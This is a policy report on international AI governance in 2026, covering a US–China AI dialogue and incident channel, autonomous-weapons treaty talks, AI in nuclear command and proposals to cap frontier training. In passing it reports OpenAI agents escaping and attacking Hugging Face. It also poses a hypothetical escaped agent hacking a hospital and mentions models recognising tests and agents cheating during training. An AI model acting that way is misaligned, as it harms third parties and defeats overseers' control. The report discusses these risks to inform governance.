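| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
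| Terminology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice |
| Place in global governance | Dialogue must not turn into global governance | The UN should be the main channel |

The two accounts agree on the practical points but differ over the name, and the White House seems to have overstated China's consent. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson does not say that China will use the new term, and Chinese officials have kept saying "AI". The disagreement is harmless while everyone knows that Trump means AI in general by "superintelligence". It could matter a great deal in a treaty, because researchers use the word in a much narrower sense, and a company could argue that rules on superintelligence did not apply to any of its models.

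Neither announcement defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. The presidents did not promise to limit, test or inspect any model. China separately announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

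On 28 September a foreign reporter asked in Beijing whether the new mechanism reflected American thinking more than Chinese, since China had favoured a broad multilateral approach and the United States a narrow one with early warnings. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, gives the question in full in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the talks with Washington a way to spread AI's benefits and part of building a stable relationship, Xinhua reported. The agreed text supports the reporter's suggestion, since it has nothing on access for developing countries, China's usual priority.

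### From Washington to Shenzhen

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen in November, beside a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent described what he expected from it in a speech in New York on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting on AI safety. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, lists his aims:

- The meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".
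- The two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.
- They would also compare ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

He said the two sides had agreed to establish the direct channel for serious incidents, so it was apparently not yet running seven weeks after the Washington summit. The exchange on testing would be the most useful item for a later treaty, because if American and Chinese testers measured the same dangerous abilities in the same way, negotiators could write a limit that meant the same thing in both countries. But Bessent described the exchange only as an expectation, and he added that nobody should harbor illusions about the differences between the two powers.

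Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a firmer agreement than Trump did in the NBC interview on which the article relies. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, acknowledging that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he opposed strong regulations to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them.

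Trump described a shared opinion that some guardrails are good, but his remarks did not commit either government to a test, a deadline or a limit on companies. They were still a change of tone from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two summits' only firm results on AI are therefore the dialogue to exchange views and the promise to open a channel, both from Washington.

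### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was originally a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose written text because a leader can easily misunderstand a live translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

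The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the link to tell Moscow that the planes were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

The hotline left each leader to decide when to write, but later agreements made some messages compulsory. From 1971 each side had to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, whose staff exchange routine notices around the clock. For example, a centre gives at least 24 hours' notice of a planned long-range missile test, so the other side knows what its radar is seeing.

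| | Hotline | Risk reduction centres | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A leader's decision in a crisis | Events that treaties list in advance | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Who receives it | Operators, who pass it to the leader | Duty officers at the US State Department and Russia's defence ministry | Not specified |
| What it contains | Free text | Mostly standard notices | Not specified |

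An AI channel would need to work more like the centres than the hotline, because officials would have to handle technical reports before anyone knew whether presidents should be involved. Suppose an agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and may suspect an intelligence agency. If the US government quickly reports that a company has lost control of an agent, and explains how to recognise it and what the company is doing to stop it, China has less reason to retaliate.

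A channel between the two governments works only if Washington knows about an incident. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and slower still to warn Australia. Each government would have to require its companies to report quickly to an office with technical staff, and the September announcements include no such requirement. If the channel covers only threats to national security, officials might not disclose a break-in at a private firm like Hugging Face, although it could be the first sign of a wider problem.

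A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the call is answered, the receiver must decide whether to believe the message, since a government could blame a runaway agent for a cyberattack it had ordered, or might sincerely pass on a company's mistaken account. The United States and Russia extended their risk reduction centres to cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and Russia denied interfering. No channel can stop an agent or prove who sent it, and a channel between two countries does not warn any others.

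### Chips and distrust

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia, according to BigGo Finance. The meeting produced no breakthrough on chips or on China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets.

Supporters of export controls argue that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips, so a rival without them falls behind. Some add that a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. In the Security Council in September, its ambassador accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and of forcing other countries to take sides, Pandey reports.

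American policy on chip exports has also gone back and forth. The Trump administration blocked one Nvidia chip for China in April 2025 and allowed it again that July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger one in return for a quarter of the revenue. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the trade truce of autumn 2025 delayed until 10 November 2026 an export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. It is odd to trade the controls for other concessions if they protect national security. Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that American arguments about AI safety are a bargaining tool if the export controls are one.

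The United States also distrusts China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. An American company that fears theft will be slow to share details of how its model failed, which is the information an incident channel most needs.

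The controls would also complicate any limit on computing power. If both countries froze their capacity at present levels, China would be accepting the large American lead that the Scientific Panel found. It would probably want either chips, which American law is meant to keep from it, or a rule that let it catch up.

### The G20 in Miami

Trump hosts the G20 leaders at his golf club near Miami in December. He and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there, and that meeting is a better opportunity for agreement on AI than the summit itself. Stan reports that Trump has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a joint text with new duties for AI companies is very unlikely. The two presidents could still take a modest but useful step, such as naming the offices that will run the incident channel.

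Britain, which takes over for 2027, has nearly the opposite plan. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards. A working arrangement between the United States and China would make it harder for American officials to dismiss common standards as impossible.

### Whether a deal between two helps a treaty of many

Several treaties began with an understanding between rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks of the hotline agreement in 1963, then opened it to others, and more than a hundred states joined. In 2013 Xi and President Obama agreed to work together to reduce the use of a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. Three years later, the parties to the Montreal Protocol added those refrigerants to the chemicals it controls. In both cases, other governments joined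 after the most important states had agreed.

Other countries may also reject such a deal. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord among themselves. Several governments that had been left out of the drafting objected, and the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. Two powers may stop once they have dealt with the dangers they pose to each other. The American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles never became a treaty for all nuclear states.

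For AI, the direct talks are more likely to help than to harm, because the UN has not brought the two leading powers together. Wu reports that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable. Officials who meet regularly to compare tests and incidents might produce definitions that others could use.

So far, though, the dialogue has helped only slightly. The Trump administration presents it as an alternative to global governance, while China presents it as a supplement to the UN, so they do not agree on where it should lead. The incident channel offers the easiest way to find out where it will lead. Singapore has proposed an international pilot for incident reports, and Washington and Beijing could adopt the pilot's reporting form and definition of a serious incident without joining it. If they do not share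 even a form and a definition with other countries, governments such as Australia's will have to rely on whatever companies choose to tell them.

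## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command of AI. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over almost the same wording for more than ten years, in talks about weapons that choose their own targets. By autumn 2026 they had an agreed text, and a large majority favoured turning it into a treaty. Early on 21 November, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled for two more years of drafting.

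### Why armed forces have their own talks

Most agreements on AI exclude military uses. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. This is partly because international humanitarian law already governs war. It requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before they attack. Arms diplomats, military lawyers and officers, rather than digital ministries, negotiate these rules. Many governments would also refuse to sign a civilian text that exposed their weapons programmes to scrutiny.

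The split has a cost, because an army and a hospital can use the same model, and no forum looks at both uses.

| Forum | Subject | How it decides | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 parties | Two more years to draft an instrument |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly | All arms questions | Majority vote, not binding | Had backed negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five |
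| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Military AI in general | Each government signs or declines | Third declaration, with 35 signatures |
| Statements by nuclear-armed states | AI in nuclear command | Each government for itself | Pledges from four of the nine |

### The convention and its expert group

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework convention whose five protocols each restrict a type of weapon or its remains. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, which is why supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted to negotiate it under this convention. The convention's record since then is poor. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) notes that the latest protocol, on unexploded munitions, is from 2003, and blames the practice of deciding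 by consensus. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

The parties first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three years later they set up a formal group of governmental experts, open to every party. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The mention of an instrument was for the states that wanted a treaty, and leaving its nature open let the others hold out for guidelines.

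This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that states hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. It finished on 4 September 2026. The next week Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told a meeting of the parties that it had met formally for 30 days in three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, is the best public record of what each government thought of the result.

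### What the draft said

The chair revised a "rolling text" after each round. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the type of target beforehand, or if it only damages objects. The definition does not mention AI, so an older automatic gun on a warship could also meet it. The group left open whether to exclude some types of system later.

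The draft then prohibits three things:

- using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law;
- using one whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- using one to attack civilians or civilian objects.

Humanitarian law already contains most of this. The second prohibition would have been the most useful, because it applies the law to software that behaves unpredictably.

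For every other autonomous weapon, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during flight, and that either someone can switch it off in time or it disables itself. They should also test it, train its operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Nearly all of these measures are worded with "should", but the draft says states "must" keep individuals answerable and have a way to investigate possible violations.

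The term "context-appropriate" is a compromise that leaves an old disagreement unresolved. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, asks for "meaningful human control". American defence policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require anyone to supervise each strike. Under the compromise, each army would decide for itself which context it was in. Limiting a weapon to a set area and time might be enough in the open sea, while in a city a person might have to approve every attack.

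### A loitering munition under the draft

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. An army might program one to search a 10-by-10-kilometre area for 40 minutes and destroy a tank. Image-recognition software compares the camera's images with its model of a tank, and the drone attacks the first match.

The munition meets the definition because, although the commander chose tanks as the target, it selects the individual vehicle and strikes it without an operator's approval. A version that can also wait for approval probably meets the definition too, because the definition covers what a weapon "can" do.

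Under the draft, whether the munition can lawfully be used depends on the place. It is legal in a desert with no civilians, where the commander can foresee the likely effects and the orders limit them. Over farmland where families are fleeing in tractors and buses, the software may mistake a covered trailer for an armoured vehicle. The draft prohibits the attack if the commander can't anticipate how often that will happen.

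If the attack is allowed, the orders already meet several of the recommended limits, because they restrict the drone to one type of target, one area, 40 minutes and a single strike. A swarm of 50 such drones would need tighter limits. The drone should also disable itself if it finds no target. The army should review the drone's legality and test it in realistic conditions before using it, and repeat the review after a software update that changes how the drone recognises tanks. If the drone hits a bus, the state must be able to investigate, and people remain responsible for the strike.

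The draft recommends restricting autonomous weapons to military objects but does not include a ban on targeting people. The Red Cross wants such a ban because wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected persons and may look much like other soldiers on camera.

### What the experts cut in September

The final report is weaker than the provisional December draft. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil listed what had been removed: the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, the need to trace their actions, and the recognition that the law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the loss of references to ethics and to the legal review of modified systems.

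In the example of the drone over farmland, a lawyer would therefore have to rely on the general ban on indiscriminate attacks, without a rule written for autonomous weapons. The munition's next software update might not get a new review.

The wording on control changed as well. Delegates who described the final text mostly spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that the text allows one machine to control another. The change may be only stylistic, but military lawyers will notice it.

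The report passed by consensus, which the chair called a monumental result. It gives 128 states a shared description of an autonomous weapon, which they had failed to agree on for years, and affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report failed to reflect all the progress in the talks but was enough to start negotiations. This assessment is fair because negotiators can restore material that the experts removed.

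### Votes, reports and appeals

The First Committee, in which all UN members discuss arms, has voted on autonomous weapons four times.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
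| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Assembly's requests grew stronger while the majority stayed about the same size. In 2023 it only asked the Secretary-General to collect views. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York the next May, also open to states outside the convention. The October 2026 text called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations". The United States voted for the first two resolutions but began voting against them under President Trump.

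In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. That October, he and the president of the Red Cross repeated the deadline. He made the request again in his 2024 report, which otherwise summarised submissions from governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups. A second report in 2025 gathered views on military AI more widely, including software that recommends targets or plans operations, on which states agree even less.

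Regional groups made similar appeals. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué, which they agreed in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community issued a declaration that September. West African states followed with a communiqué in Freetown in April 2024. Few of these countries make such weapons, but many fear that armed groups or neighbours will buy them cheaply.

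In late September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York also called for treaty negotiations, as the Future of Life Institute reported in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November*.

Campaigners' counts of support can mislead when compared, because they don't all measure the same thing. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had taken that view by August 2026. The coalition's November figure of 98, from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts states that back or are open to a binding instrument, whatever their view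 of that draft.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A clear majority backed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, offered by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee on the subject.

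Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks moved behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank.

| When | Wording under discussion | What the majority had conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, but every key word was in dispute |
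| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to codify existing law | A clear promise of new rules |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its binding status |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions |

Delegates said informally that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold's account relies partly on such talk, and his organisation had a stake in the outcome, but other reports agree on the result. The expert group will work in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether its text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

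The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The verb argued over that night matters less than a negotiating body's purpose and voting rules. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later. That committee knew it was writing a treaty and could vote if consensus failed. The experts on autonomous weapons have neither advantage. They have made some progress by moving from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any party can still stop them at the end. Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty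 or treaty negotiations.

### The opponents and their arguments

Russia told the parties in September that humanitarian law already covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, which is possible because machines do not panic or take revenge. But limits on where and how long a precise weapon may search for targets would barely reduce its usefulness. On the legal point, Austria answered that leaving control to each state would produce a "myriad of national approaches", so armies could apply the same law in contradictory ways.

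The American delegate was warmer about the experts' report, praised its definition and its passages on human judgment, and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, JURIST reports. Some of its requests were reasonable, because how the law applies to modified software is a hard technical question. After a decade, though, requests for more time were much less persuasive, and the Red Cross delegate used about a dozen synonyms for "finished" to describe the old mandate.

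India voted against the 2023 resolution but not the later ones. It wanted the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the principles they have agreed on. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel sets of rules. Israel stressed that the report did not settle whether an instrument would be binding. China hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and neither asked for a treaty nor opposed one.

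Singapore, which had raised the idea of a UN convention on civilian AI, was cautious about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its delegate called a binding treaty the gold standard but doubted that it would be effective unless the states that build these weapons joined.

### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty have a precedent for going ahead anyway. In May 1996 the parties to the same convention agreed only to modest limits on landmines. That October Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Even so, production and trade fell sharply, and the American military almost entirely stopped using such mines.

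Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine had also abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, so a treaty joined only by willing states might lack many of the countries most likely to fight with such weapons soon. Violators would also be harder to shame, because the wreck of a drone rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target, whereas a landmine is easy to recognise.

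Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people must now look elsewhere. They could organise their own conference or ask the General Assembly to convene one. A third option is to use Article 8 of the weapons convention, which Panama mentioned in September. The article lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, but that conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself.

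Some supporters of negotiations want to hold them within the convention. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, cautioned against moving the subject to another forum, because the convention brings rivals together. The majority will probably let the experts work for at least the first of their two years before it splits over whether to leave. The case for leaving is stronger than it was in September, because the convention's members, who decide by consensus, have now failed to open negotiations despite having an agreed text and a large majority in favour.

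### The summits on military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, covers military uses of AI from logistics software to targeting. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its short call to action. At the same meeting, the United States launched its own political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states later joined. South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, where about 60 countries, but not China, backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action".

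At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of about 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined, though the principles would have been easy to follow: human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, and some sharing of information where national security allows.

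The hosts of the first two summits had meanwhile taken military AI to the General Assembly, which adopted their resolution in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for the Secretary-General's second report.

### AI in nuclear command

The only joint promise the United States and China have made about military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither government's public account of their 2026 dialogue on AI added anything to this. The statement is not binding and provides no way to verify compliance. Agreeing to it required little of either side, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission.

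The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined a comparable pledge.

In November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution, promoted by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control as they add AI to these systems. The vote was 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already promised much of what it called for. They probably objected less to human control than to letting the Assembly set conditions on their arsenals.

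An incident from 1983 shows why "informing" is the important word in the 2022 pledge. On 26 September that year, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had no authority to launch a strike. If a program in his place had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, which is all the Lima statement requires.

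## Proposals to limit or ban the most capable systems, and how compliance would be checked

The pledges on nuclear command rest on trust, since nobody outside a government can check what informs its leaders. Limits on developing AI would need stronger checks, because a state that obeyed them while a rival cheated could fall behind in military and economic power. Researchers, campaigners, some lawmakers and, most recently, OpenAI have proposed limits ranging from a list of forbidden uses to a worldwide halt to training large models.

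### Red lines and bans

Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly of September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, backed it along with 70 organisations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. As of early December 2026, governments had no such agreement.

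Some of these red lines are easier to keep than others. A government can decide to stop using AI for mass surveillance, but deciding that an AI agent must never escape does not ensure that it won't. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A red line on a system's behaviour works only if developers must show in advance that the system will not cross it, so negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as proof.

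Other campaigns would ban superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement against developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In 2026 a group of Canadian lawmakers campaigned for a treaty against superintelligence. The Canadian government negotiates and ratifies treaties, so the lawmakers can press ministers but cannot open talks themselves. Canada would be a plausible sponsor because it has signed the Council of Europe's convention, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration.

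Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. On the day company heads addressed the Security Council in September 2026, his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, had proposed banning superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban AI that improves AI and systems able to break out of their environment. Both would come before superintelligence and are much easier to recognise, and OpenAI's agents arguably broke out of their environment in July.

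A ban that covers only superintelligence would take effect too late. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. A workable ban therefore has to limit something that can be measured earlier.

| What the limit measures | When a checker can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking | Once a model exists, at least in part | Tests can miss an ability, and some models recognise tests |
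| Training compute | Before training starts | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| How well a model predicts text | During and after the first stage of training | It leaves out what a model learns later |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before it exists. They chose to limit compute instead, as the best available substitute.

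### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI moved gradually toward supporting limits. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recommended that leading developers share safety standards, and treated a slowdown of the whole field as a question for further research. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called in 2026 for an international body that could slow development if necessary. In November, Pachocki suggested a way to measure the limit.

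His measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

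Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

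Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

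Perplexity is a useful measure because developers already track it and it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. But companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, the first model scores 0.77 per token and the second 0.59. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing scores per token would make them appear closer to the limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this distortion.

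A harder problem to fix is that perplexity describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards a model for solving problems or following instructions. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the company's pretraining scores also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

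Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend a pause finding better ways to train models. Heavier use of reinforcement learning would be a bad outcome, since OpenAI found that complex cheating by its agents became more frequent during training.

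In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that companies could game the perplexity measure. Their deliberately silly example is a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that, but they might have to read the training code to catch subtler tricks. They add that companies could save up the methods they found during a pause and use them all at once when it ended, or that the methods could be stolen before then. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable outsider judges it, because it would gain time and companies could amend it.

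That conclusion seems right if perplexity is used as one measure among several. A voluntary limit that each company measured for itself would, on its own, have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, have written the fullest draft treaty against superintelligence. They believe that current methods would produce systems nobody can control, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make up its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

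The draft counts training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report beforehand, with the code and data; use approved methods only; obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the Technical Body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
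| Above 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The upper limit is strict enough that some existing models exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. People could go on using these models but could not train them much further. The institute compares this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped existing warships to get below agreed totals.

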